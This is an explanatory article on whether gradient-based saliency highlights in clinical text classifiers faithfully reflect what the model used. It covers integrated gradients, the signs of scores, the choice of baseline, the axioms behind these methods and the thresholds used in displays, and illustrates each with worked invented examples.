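# Faithfulness of saliency explanations in clinical text classifiers

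## Clinical text classifiers and the word lists shown with their predictions

A clinical text classifier is a computer model that takes the written notes in a patient's record and assigns them a label, such as a diagnosis code, or a probability, such as the chance that the patient will die in hospital. Developers often display the prediction with a highlight list, a handful of words from the note that a scoring method has ranked as most influential. Many scoring methods use gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if its input changed slightly. The listed words may not be the reasons for the prediction, but someone who sees "intubated" and "sepsis" beside a high risk of death will probably assume they are.

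### What the classifiers predict

One common task is medical coding, which assigns machine-readable identifiers to diagnoses and procedures. Hospitals need these codes for billing and statistics. The best-known system is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) describes manual coding as sifting through thousands of words to choose from more than 140,000 codes. A coding classifier computes a probability for every code in its set. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) counts a code as predicted when its probability reaches 0.5.

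Clinical coding software usually suggests codes for a person to accept or reject. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, ran a randomised trial of one such tool, Easy-ICD, with 17 participants in Norway and Sweden. The tool suggests five to seven codes for a passage, and the coder can accept some or none of them. It cut median coding time on long notes by 46%, or about two minutes, but did not significantly change coding time on short notes. Accuracy did not improve significantly on either kind. The trial measured the effect of suggested codes, but not what highlighted evidence would add.

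Other classifiers predict what will happen to the patient. For death in hospital, the label comes from the hospital's records. *Three-level Hierarchical Transformer Networks for Long-sequence and Multiple Clinical Documents Classification* (2021) used a field in the admissions table that marks patients who died, and left out discharge summaries because they state the outcome.

Length of stay is harder to predict than death. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, trained models on admission notes to predict both, and the models scored higher on death. Even a simple model that only counts words predicted death fairly well, which suggests that most notes contain clear hints of a raised risk. Length of stay also depends on non-medical factors, such as insurance. A highlight list for a long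 predicted stay will still contain words from the note, even when the note doesn't contain the reason for the long stay.

Researchers turn length of hospital stay into a classification task by dividing stays into groups. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, uses four groups. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) divides 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones into two groups, according to whether the stay was above or below the median.

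### The MIMIC hospital records

Much of the published research uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which holds records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the version used in many of these studies. This version contains vital signs, laboratory results, medications, notes, diagnosis codes and survival data. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) reports that it covers 46,520 patients who were in critical care between 2001 and 2012.

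The successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 patients and 94,458 intensive care stays from 2008 to 2022. Its notes are released separately as *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, with three underscores replacing every name or other identifying detail. A discharge summary is a long narrative of why the patient came in and what happened during the stay, with instructions for afterwards. Researchers must complete training and sign a data use agreement before they can read any of it.

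*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) explains that trained professionals assigned MIMIC's diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes. A coding classifier therefore learns to reproduce those people's choices. In the release that the paper describes, only 2.1% of hospital admissions and 11.6% of intensive care stays ended in death.

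### From words to a probability

A classifier of this kind works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads as single units. A common word is usually one token, and a rare one is split into several. Beckh and colleagues give the example of "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which was split into nine pieces: HYP, ER, BI, LI, R, UB, IN, EM and IA. Each token gets its own score, so a display that doesn't merge the pieces may highlight "pirin" where the note has "aspirin".

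The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, successive layers adjust each list according to the other tokens in the note. "Sepsis" therefore ends up with different numbers after "no evidence of" than after "worsening". The last layer produces one number for each label, called a logit.

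For a yes-or-no label the logit is the log-odds of the prediction. If *p* is the probability of death, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds *z* are their natural logarithm:

*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and in reverse *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, +2.2 about 0.9, and −2.2 about 0.1. The scale has no upper or lower limit, which makes it convenient for adding up influences. One extra unit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 if the log-odds start at 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if they start at 3.

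Each explanation is for one model output, called the target score, such as the log-odds of death or of one diagnosis. In medical coding, each code has its own target score, so the same note can have a different list of highlighted words for each code.

### How a highlight list reaches a reader

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) describes a system that joins all the notes from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay into one document of up to 8,192 tokens and computes a probability of death. A gradient method then gives every token a saliency score, which expresses the token's influence on the target score.

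The software then edits the scored words to make them readable, in several steps that play no part in the prediction. It merges word pieces into words, collapses repeated words into one entry with the peak score, joins a negation to the word after it ("denies pain") and drops most common function words. A threshold then removes the words with weaker scores, leaving two short ranked lists. One holds supporting terms, which raised the target score, such as "poor prognosis" or "opacification". The other holds opposing terms, which lowered it, such as "nsr" (normal sinus rhythm, an ordinary heartbeat) or "transfer to step-down".

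Bakumenko and colleagues envision an intensive care dashboard that would rank patients by risk. A nurse or rapid-response team would review any patient whose risk was above a locally chosen level. So far they have tested the system only on past MIMIC-III records. Hou and Wang, who used scoring methods other than gradients, coloured words in the note itself. One of their displays used different colours for words that pointed to death and words that pointed to survival, with stronger shades for higher scores, and coloured only a top percentage of words.

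Medical coders mostly need help finding the relevant passage in a note. The documents that Beckh and colleagues studied averaged about 2,000 words, and the passages that human coders had marked as evidence averaged about two tokens. Beckh and colleagues assume that a highlight is often enough if it leads the coder to the right part of the note. Some coders may read no further. When coders rated the evidence from *MKE-Coder* (2025), a coding system for Chinese records, the top rating meant that they could trust the suggested code without reading the rest of the record.

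The other use of the word list is to check the model. According to *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), readers expect an explanation of a clinical text classifier to indicate whether it relies on legitimate clinical descriptors. A clinician deciding whether to believe a risk estimate needs to see the words that the classifier used, whereas a coder looking for where a note mentions hypertension can use any method that finds it, regardless of which words the classifier used.

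Some newer coding systems produce evidence without gradient scores. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) prompts a large language model to extract evidence from the note before outputting the codes. The model generates this evidence as text, and it is again an open question whether the evidence reflects how the model arrived at the codes.

### Sensible words and the words the model used

Suppose a classifier assigns the code for shingles, and the highlight list shows "shingles" and "rash". A coder would accept that at once. But the classifier may have relied mostly on "acyclovir", an antiviral drug that doctors prescribe for shingles and other herpes infections. The code is right for this patient but may be wrong for the next patient on acyclovir, and the coder could not see that risk from the list.

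A classifier could plausibly rely on a drug name to predict a disease. Beckh and colleagues found model evidence that included "acyclovir" as well as "shingles", and "ACE" (from the name of a class of blood-pressure drugs) as well as "hypertension". They argue that a drug the patient took before admission hints at a disease but should not be the main explanation, and that a drug given after the diagnosis explains nothing. Those lists at least showed the drug names to the reader. Lists without them would have looked better, even if the classifier had relied on them.

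Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call it dangerous to confuse the two, and write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". Edin and colleagues argue that when a model misclassifies a note or relies on irrelevant words, an explanation can look plausible only if it does not reflect what the model did. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word list alone whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use indirect tests because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly.

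Editing a word list can make it more plausible without changing the model. Miok and colleagues scored words with LIME, a method that removes words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. They took the ten top-scoring words from each of 20 discharge summaries. The most frequent entries included numbers, words such as "no" and "and", and underscores, which probably stand in for names in MIMIC. After filtering, the top entries for the same predictions included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

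### A worked note with known contributions

With a real classifier nobody knows the right list in advance, so it helps to have a case where the answer is fixed. Here is an invented note:

> Elderly patient with sepsis, lactate rising, intubated overnight. Afebrile today. Ambulating before admission. Diet on hold.

Another invented classifier predicts death in hospital by adding up one fixed number per word. With every word blanked out, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.5. Starting at 0 keeps the arithmetic simple, though a classifier fitted to intensive care patients, of whom roughly one in nine dies, would start nearer −2. Only seven words change the log-odds.

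| Word | Contribution to the log-odds of death | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| intubated | +1.40 | 4.06 |
| lactate | +0.90 | 2.46 |
| sepsis | +0.50 | 1.65 |
| elderly | +0.20 | 1.22 |
| ambulating | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| afebrile | −0.35 | 0.70 |
| diet | −0.05 | 0.95 |

The four supporting terms add up to +3.00 and the three opposing terms to −0.85. The total is 2.15 in log-odds, or a probability of about 0.90. A term's sign shows only whether it raised or lowered the target score. "Afebrile" is an opposing term because it lowered the log-odds of death, not because it reports the absence of a fever.

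A display that lists "lactate", "sepsis" and "elderly" for this patient would seem plausible to most clinicians, because all three are sensible concerns. But it would not be very faithful, because it omits "intubated", which contributed almost as much as the three together. Blanking "intubated" lowers the log-odds to 0.75 and the probability to 0.68, while blanking "elderly" lowers the probability only to 0.88. We can check this by arithmetic because the classifier is additive and the table lists its true contributions.

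Language models are not additive. The effect of "lactate" depends on whether "rising" or "normal" follows it, and blanking two words together can change the output by more or less than the sum of the separate changes. Bakumenko and colleagues' system has one additive step, at the end, where it computes the final risk from a weighted sum of two logits, one from the notes and one from the vital signs. The split between those two sources is exact, and the median share of the notes was about 37%. The notes model has no such sum over words, so a score for "intubated" is an estimate, and two reasonable methods can give different estimates.

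## How gradients give each word a score, and what its sign means

Gradient methods estimate a word's influence from slopes, the rates at which the target score changes as each number in the word's embedding changes. The three most common scores are the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. A word's score can differ in size and even in sign from one method to another, because the methods measure the slopes at different places and multiply them by different things.

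### The plain gradient and gradient times input

Let *x* stand for all the embedding numbers of a note, joined into one long list, and *F*(*x*) for the target score, such as the log-odds of death. A note of 500 tokens with 768 numbers each gives a list of 384,000 entries. The plain gradient of entry *i* is the partial derivative

∂*F* / ∂*x*ᵢ

which is the change in *F* per unit of change in *x*ᵢ while all the other entries stay the same. One backward pass through the network produces all 384,000 slopes. That makes gradient scores cheap compared with methods such as LIME, which run the model on many altered copies of the note.

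A slope shows how sensitive the target score is to a word, which is different from how much the word contributed. In a linear model, a feature contributes its coefficient times its value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as a deep network's counterpart of the coefficient, which makes gradient times input a reasonable first attempt at a contribution:

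*x*ᵢ × ∂*F* / ∂*x*ᵢ

Gradient times input is a straight-line estimate of how far *F* would fall if *x*ᵢ went to zero. It is exact for a linear model and can be badly wrong for any other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function *F* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the point (1, 1) as a running example. Suppose *x*₁ switches on the word "lactate" and *x*₂ switches on "rising", so *F* goes up by 1 only when the note has both words. Each slope is 1 and each value is 1, so gradient times input gives each word a score of 1. These scores add up to 2, although the two words together raised *F* by only 1.

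A word's slope can also be zero because the function has flattened out at the finished note, even if the word greatly raised the target on the way there.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to measure the slope along a whole route instead of at its end. The route starts at a baseline *x*′, a reference input meant to represent the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the real note *x*. The score of entry *i* is

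IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

The input is the baseline at α = 0, the note at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The integral is the average slope along this path, and the factor in front is the change in entry *i* from the baseline to the note.

The scores add up to the total change in the target. To see why, let *g*(α) be the target score at point α on the route. By the chain rule, *g*′(α) is the sum over all entries of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) times the slope at that point. Integrating *g*′ from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), and integrating the sum term by term gives the integrated gradients. Therefore

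Σ IGᵢ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

This property is called completeness. In the "lactate rising" example with a baseline of (0, 0), both entries equal α at point α, so each slope is also α and averages ½. Each word therefore gets ½, and the total is 1, as completeness requires. For the additive classifier in the worked note, whose slopes never change, the method would return the exact true contributions, including +1.40 for "intubated".

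Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the right total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the target and adding steps if the two differ. Sarpong and Commey point out that gradient times input is the one-step version with a baseline of zero.

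For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every embedding value is zero, although no real text has such embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the limit of unimportance. Other systems use padding or mask tokens as the baseline.

### From several hundred numbers to one per word

Each token still has hundreds of scores, one for each number in its embedding, but the display shows only one score per word. In an invented example, each token has three numbers, and the tokenizer has split "aspirin" into "as" and "pirin". The score is gradient times input.

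| Piece | Embedding | Gradient | Products | Sum of products | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as | 0.5, −1.0, 2.0 | 0.6, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.30, −0.10, −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.68 |
| pirin | 1.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.30, −0.10, −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.37 |

Adding the products for a word's pieces keeps the sign. "As" lowered the target score by an estimated 0.40 and "pirin" raised it by 0.10, so "aspirin" scores −0.30 and is an opposing term. Integrated gradients scores can be added the same way. This preserves completeness, so the word scores still add up to the change in the target score.

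The last column is the norm of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared components. A norm is never negative, so readers could tell from it that "aspirin" was influential, but not whether the word raised or lowered the risk. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, and the score then depends on when the software takes them. "Aspirin" scores 0.30 if the software takes them after merging the word's two pieces, but 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 if it takes them before, because the pieces can no longer cancel.

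Sarpong and Commey list the plain gradient in both a signed and an absolute form. The signed form is hard to interpret for an embedding, because adding up a token's raw slopes gives the effect of raising every number in its embedding by the same small amount, and no edit to the note does that. The plain gradient is therefore best read as a measure of strength alone, and showing supporting and opposing terms separately requires one of the other two scores.

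Merging a word's pieces by their mean instead of their sum never changes its sign, since the mean is the sum divided by the number of pieces, but it does change the ranking of words. If each of the nine pieces of "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" scores +0.10, the word's score is +0.90 by sum and +0.10 by mean. Summing favours rare words that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces, and rare words in clinical notes are often the technical ones. Averaging removes that advantage but gives up completeness. Many displays also divide all the scores in a note by the same positive number to fit a colour scale. This preserves signs and order, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the target, and a reader can't compare their sizes between patients.

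### What a sign is relative to

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A positive score is a share of a rise from *F*(*x*′) to *F*(*x*), or an amount that other words' negative scores partly offset. That meaning depends on the choice of *F* and *x*′.

Changing only the baseline can reverse a score's sign. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the log-odds of diabetes for every unit of blood glucose, and a patient's glucose is 148. Glucose then scores +0.96 against a baseline of 100 and −0.64 against a baseline of 180. Both scores are correct, because the patient's value is above the first baseline and below the second. Similarly, "mild" in "mild pneumonia" might raise the log-odds of death compared with padding but lower them compared with the word "severe".

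The choice of target, *F*, matters just as much. Sundararajan and colleagues define *F* as a number between 0 and 1, in effect a probability, while Sarpong and Commey define it as the logit of the chosen class. For a yes-or-no label, both choices give a word the same sign at any single point, because the probability's slope is the logit's slope multiplied by a positive number, *p*(1 − *p*). With integrated gradients, the signs can differ if the word's slope changes sign along the route, because this factor gives more weight to the parts of the route where *p* is near 0.5.

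When a model must choose one label from many, the two targets can disagree even at a single point. The usual conversion from logits to probabilities is *p*_c = e^(*z*_c) / Σ e^(*z*_k), where *z*_c is the logit of label *c* and the sum runs over all labels. Its slope is

∂*p*_c / ∂*x*ᵢ = *p*_c × (∂*z*_c / ∂*x*ᵢ − Σ *p*_k ∂*z*_k / ∂*x*ᵢ)

A word raises the probability of a label only if it raises that label's logit by more than the weighted average over all labels. If the possible causes of death are pneumonia, sepsis and stroke, and each has a logit of 0, then each has a probability of 0.33. A word that adds 1 to the logit for pneumonia and 3 to the logit for sepsis lowers the probability of pneumonia to 0.11. The word is therefore a supporting term for pneumonia if the target is the logit, but an opposing term if the target is the probability.

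A negative score doesn't mean that a finding is reassuring. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, although the interior of a lesion isn't a sign of health. The researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

### A signed contrast between HIGH and LOW risk

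Large language models have no built-in output for a diagnosis, so anyone explaining them has to construct a target from the words they might produce. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this for two Qwen-2.5 models and two Llama-3.1 models in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They turned the records of 768 women in a public diabetes dataset into short descriptions and asked each model to classify diabetes risk with one word, HIGH or LOW.

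A model can write "HIGH", "High" or "high", with or without a space in front, so Liu and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the variants of each answer. Their target was the log-odds contrast

*S* = ln(*q*_HIGH / *q*_LOW)

where *q* is the total probability of one answer's variants. The two answers together took at least 98% of the probability in every run. *S* is also the log-odds of HIGH once every other possible word is out of the running, so it behaves like the logit of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier.

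Gradient times input is linear in the target, so each word's score for the contrast between HIGH and LOW is its score for ln *q*_HIGH minus its score for ln *q*_LOW. The subtraction removes whatever the two scores have in common. For example, the instruction to answer with exactly one word probably makes both answers more likely, so it would have a positive score if the target were HIGH alone, but could score close to zero on the contrast. Swapping the two answers would flip the sign of every word's score.

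To score each token, Liu and colleagues took the inner product of its activation (the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer) and the gradient of *S* with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input, summed over dimensions, but applied to an inner layer instead of the input embedding. A positive score points towards HIGH and a negative one towards LOW. In deeper layers, a token's activation also carries information from earlier tokens, so the score for "148" there may partly reflect other words. Scores in the last layer were minimal, which is to be expected because the model's answer is computed from the final position in the prompt, and by the last layer the other positions can have almost no effect on it.

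One of the prompts described a 50-year-old woman with six prior pregnancies, a glucose of 148 and a body mass index of 33.6. In the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, the influential tokens included "diabetes", "pregnancies", "glucose" and "148". Liu and colleagues then added a sentence stating that missing a future case of diabetes is as bad as a false alarm. Several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", shifted from HIGH towards LOW, although the patient's glucose and its medical meaning were the same in both prompts.

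Liu and colleagues offer this one-patient comparison as an illustration, but the same sentence also moved the target across the whole dataset. The median patient's log-odds fell by 1.125 in Llama-3.1-70B, which divides the odds of HIGH by about three, and by 0.25 to 0.375 in the other three models. The models also responded erratically to stated costs. Liu and colleagues tried three wordings on each of the four models, raising the stated cost of each kind of error in turn, and the answers moved the right way for both kinds in only two of the 12 combinations. The target is a preference between two words, and it depends on the instructions as well as the patient. A positive score for "148" therefore means that the number pushed this model, under this prompt, towards the word HIGH.

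### Signs that are right only nearby

A single sign may not be enough to describe a feature's effect, even when the target and the baseline are fixed. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call a scoring method qualitatively faithful if increasing a feature with a positive score raises the output and decreasing it lowers the output, with the reverse for a negative score. The method is globally faithful if this holds for changes of any size, and locally faithful if it holds for sufficiently small ones.

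Potyka and colleagues' counterexample to global faithfulness is a model with a single feature *x*, whose output is the probability that corresponds to log-odds of *x*². The output therefore depends only on how far *x* is from zero. Raising *x* from −0.5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.50, so the sign should be negative. Raising *x* further to 1 increases the probability to 0.73, so no single sign is right for both changes. The closer *x* is to zero, the smaller the range over which its sign can be trusted, and at zero the slope is zero even though the feature clearly matters. They expect this shape in health risks, because being underweight or overweight can be a warning sign, as can low or high blood pressure.

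They then prove that the gradient is locally faithful for every differentiable classifier, and globally faithful if the output only rises or only falls as each feature increases. They also prove that a locally faithful method can never give a sign opposite to the gradient's. From this they conclude that the gradient is the best choice for continuous data.

In Potyka and colleagues' example, the three scores differ in sign, and which one is appropriate depends on the question. At *x* = −0.5, the plain gradient is −0.25, gradient times input is +0.12, and integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give +0.06. The gradient is negative because a slightly larger *x* would lower the probability. The other two are positive because *x* = −0.5 gives a higher probability than *x* = 0. A clinician who asks why this patient's risk is high needs the comparison with a baseline, while one who asks what would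 happen if the value rose slightly needs the gradient. Potyka and colleagues fairly object that averaging gradients can suggest a steady effect where there is none, though they accept that this applies to feature scores in general.

The same ambiguity affects their experiments. They compared several methods with the weights of logistic regression models on three datasets. The rank correlation with the weights was 1.000 for the gradient on every dataset, and between −0.073 and 0.272 for SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. But the gradient of a logistic regression model is its weights times a constant, so a high correlation was almost certain. SHAP compares a patient's value with typical values, so a patient with low glucose can correctly get a negative score for glucose even when its weight is positive. Such cases may explain some of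 SHAP's low correlation.

The theory covers continuous features. Words are discrete, but their embeddings are continuous, so the local guarantee applies to small changes in an embedding. However, a small change to the embedding of "sepsis" gives a point that matches no word. Removing "sepsis" from the note is a large change, and the sign of the gradient may not hold for a change that large. Potyka and colleagues themselves attribute the gradient's noisy results in language and vision to the data being discrete.

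### What the axioms guarantee

In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) applied integrated gradients to a model that reads death certificates and selects the underlying cause of death, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. World Health Organization rules determine which condition on a certificate counts as the underlying cause. Popescu and colleagues trained the model on 400,000 US certificates from 2014 to 2017 and tested it on 100,000. The public records contain only codes, so the researchers rebuilt the text from the code titles, in the form "Female, 55 years: (Acute myocardial infarction) due to (Hypertension)". The model was right 99% of the time.

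They write that integrated gradients are based on two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance, which "ensure" that the scores are faithful to the model's "behavior". Sundararajan and colleagues proposed both axioms and proved that the method satisfies them along with several others, but these guarantees are narrower than the claim about faithfulness suggests.

| Axiom | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
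|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero | The scores when many features differ |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero | Whether a feature that does matter scores above or below zero, or at zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every input get the same scores | How a model arrives at its output |
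| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in the target | How the total divides among the words |

A death certificate or a clinical note differs from a blank baseline in nearly every word, so the condition in the sensitivity axiom is hardly ever met. Completeness still applies, but Sarpong and Commey note that here it implies only that at least one feature has a nonzero score.

Three different sets of scores for the "lactate rising" function satisfy every axiom in the table. Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline and give each word ½. A route that switches on "lactate" first and then "rising" gives 0 to "lactate" and 1 to "rising", and the opposite order reverses these scores. Satisfying the axioms therefore doesn't ensure that an explanation is faithful, because these three explanations of the same prediction contradict each other.

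Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features alike. This reason is sensible, but few pairs of words in a note are interchangeable. They also concede that choosing between integrated gradients and a rival method from economics, which averages over the possible orders of switching features on, can be "somewhat subjective". If the output is the smaller of two numbers, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while the rival method splits it equally. They add that integrated gradients do not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

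Popescu and colleagues could reply that by "behavior" they meant the relation between inputs and outputs, and that they made no claim about the model's inner workings. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues addressed that weaker claim in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They proved that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about the model's behaviour. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted combination of models are the same weighted combination of its scores for the individual models (*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, 2022). Integrated gradients are complete and linear. The theorem does not show that their scores mislead for every trained model, but it rules out a general guarantee that they don't.

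The scores can still lead to discoveries. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a chemistry network's predictions, several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This made them suspect a problem with the network, and when they inspected its architecture, they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about atom pairs.

Popescu and colleagues present six examples from the death certificates, three correct predictions and three failures. For the correct predictions, the scores fit the coding rules. For instance, "prostate" scored higher than "malignant neoplasm", and many cancer codes differ only by body part. This agreement makes the explanations plausible to a coder, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness because the rules determine the correct code, not how the model chose it.

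In one failure that is harder to explain, the condition that was the true underlying cause had a positive score, while the condition the model wrongly chose had only a slightly positive one. Popescu and colleagues call this a mismatch and connect it with the model's error. But a wrong prediction still has causes within the input, and a faithful explanation should identify them. Either the model relied on the first condition to reach the wrong code, or the scores misstate how much each condition contributed. Deleting each condition in turn and rerunning the model would help show which. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude more generally that, once the question is specific, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

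## How thresholds and separation by sign change the list

A discharge summary can have 2,000 scored words, but a display has room for perhaps ten. The threshold determines which words the reader sees and can change how they interpret the explanation. Two displays of the same scores can give opposite impressions of a patient if one lists only the words that raised the predicted risk and the other also includes words that lowered it.

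### Six rules applied to the worked note

Let *s*ᵢ be the signed score of word *i* and *a*ᵢ its absolute value. In the invented note about the patient with sepsis, the scores were +1.40 for "intubated", +0.90 for "lactate", +0.50 for "sepsis", +0.20 for "elderly", −0.45 for "ambulating", −0.35 for "afebrile" and −0.05 for "diet". The table applies six rules to these scores.

| Rule | Condition for showing word *i* | Words shown |
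|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.5 | *a*ᵢ ≥ 0.5 | intubated, lactate, sepsis |
| Top four by signed score | *s*ᵢ is one of the four highest | intubated, lactate, sepsis, elderly |
| Top four by absolute score | *a*ᵢ is one of the four highest | intubated, lactate, sepsis, ambulating |
| 80% share of the total | *i* is in the shortest list, in order of *a*, that reaches 80% of Σ*a* | intubated, lactate, sepsis, ambulating |
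| Tuned cutoff | *s*ᵢ ≥ *t*, where *t* gives the best match with human annotations | intubated, lactate, sepsis |
| Sign-separated cutoffs | *s*ᵢ ≥ half the highest score, or *s*ᵢ ≤ half the lowest | intubated, lactate; ambulating, afebrile |

The fixed cutoff leaves out all the evidence against death, although the three opposing terms together multiply the odds of death by 0.43. Small changes to the cutoff rule also change the list. "Sepsis" scores exactly 0.50, so it would drop out if the software required a score above 0.5 instead of at least 0.5. A cutoff of 0.45 would add "ambulating".

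The top four words by absolute score already include "ambulating". If the display uses a single colour, a clinician sees the word beside "intubated" under a 90% risk of death and will probably read it as a reason to expect death. The clinician could easily invent a story that fits, such as a patient who was walking one day and collapsed the next. Ranking by signed score avoids this error, but it puts "elderly" fourth, though its effect was less than half as large as that of "ambulating".

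A share of the total lets the list grow when many words matter. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, define each word's share as

*P*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ / Σ *a*ⱼ

"Intubated" has 36% of the total, "lactate" 23%, "sepsis" 13% and "ambulating" 12%, so four words are needed to pass 80%. Sun and colleagues measure how complex an explanation is for a reader by the entropy of such shares, −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ. The entropy is 0 if one word has the whole score and ln 7 = 1.95 if seven words have equal scores. For the worked note it is 1.65, slightly more than for five words with equal scores, so a list of two or three words simplifies the scores a good deal.

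The total must be the sum of the absolute scores. "Intubated" and "lactate" alone make up 107% of the net total of 2.15, because negative scores cancel part of that total. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) reports a real case of this in a model that rates how similar two sentences are. At one inner layer, 38% of the scores were negative. The top 5% of scores by absolute size added up to 77% of the prediction on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. A claim that the highlighted words account for 77% of the prediction would therefore mean little for any single pair of sentences.

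To tune a cutoff, developers need notes in which people have marked the evidence. If annotators marked "intubated" and "sepsis" in the worked note, a cutoff of 0.5 on signed scores displays both words and "lactate". Precision (the share of displayed words that annotators marked) is then two thirds, recall (the share of marked words that are displayed) is 1, and the F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.80. F1 falls to 0.50 with a cutoff of 0.9 and to 0.67 with a cutoff of 0.2. Developers repeat this over many notes and keep the best cutoff. Sun and colleagues avoid choosing one by using every score in turn as the cutoff and averaging the precision, weighting each value by the gain in recall.

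Annotators normally mark the evidence for a label, so a term that opposes the label counts as a mistake however much it influenced the model, and tuning favours cutoffs that exclude it. Tuning selects the cutoff whose list most resembles a human's, which is a form of plausibility. In medical coding, a tuned cutoff can also leave a code with no highlighted words.

### Separate cutoffs and different scales

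The sign-separated rule in the table uses cutoffs of +0.70 for supporting words and −0.225 for opposing words. It is the only one of the six rules that shows both "ambulating" and "afebrile". But it shows "afebrile", at −0.35, and hides "sepsis", at 0.50. The list therefore includes a word that mattered less than one it leaves out, which most readers would not expect.

The cutoffs are also relative, so each side shows at least one word whenever any word has that sign. If the note did not mention that the patient was afebrile and had been ambulating, "diet" would be the strongest opposing term, and the opposing cutoff would be −0.025. The display would then present "diet" as the evidence against death, although it would lower the probability of death only from 0.953 to 0.950. Top-*k* rules have the same fault, since a list of four has four words even when one word accounts for nearly all of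 the effect.

A guaranteed highlight does no harm for some purposes. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that highlights tokens in example texts and passes them to a language model, which describes what they have in common. The paper compares a cutoff taken from the highest scores in the whole dataset with a percentile cutoff low enough to highlight a minimum number of distinct strings. The descriptions scored best with the percentile rule and a minimum of one. A guaranteed highlight is useful there because the model must have something to describe, but a clinician needs to know when there is no opposing evidence worth mentioning.

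A display can colour words by sign without using a separate cutoff for each sign. With a single cutoff of 0.3 on the absolute scores, the worked note would show "intubated", "lactate" and "sepsis" in one colour and "ambulating" and "afebrile" in another, and every displayed word would have a higher absolute score than every hidden one. For a note this short, that list is better than one made with separate cutoffs.

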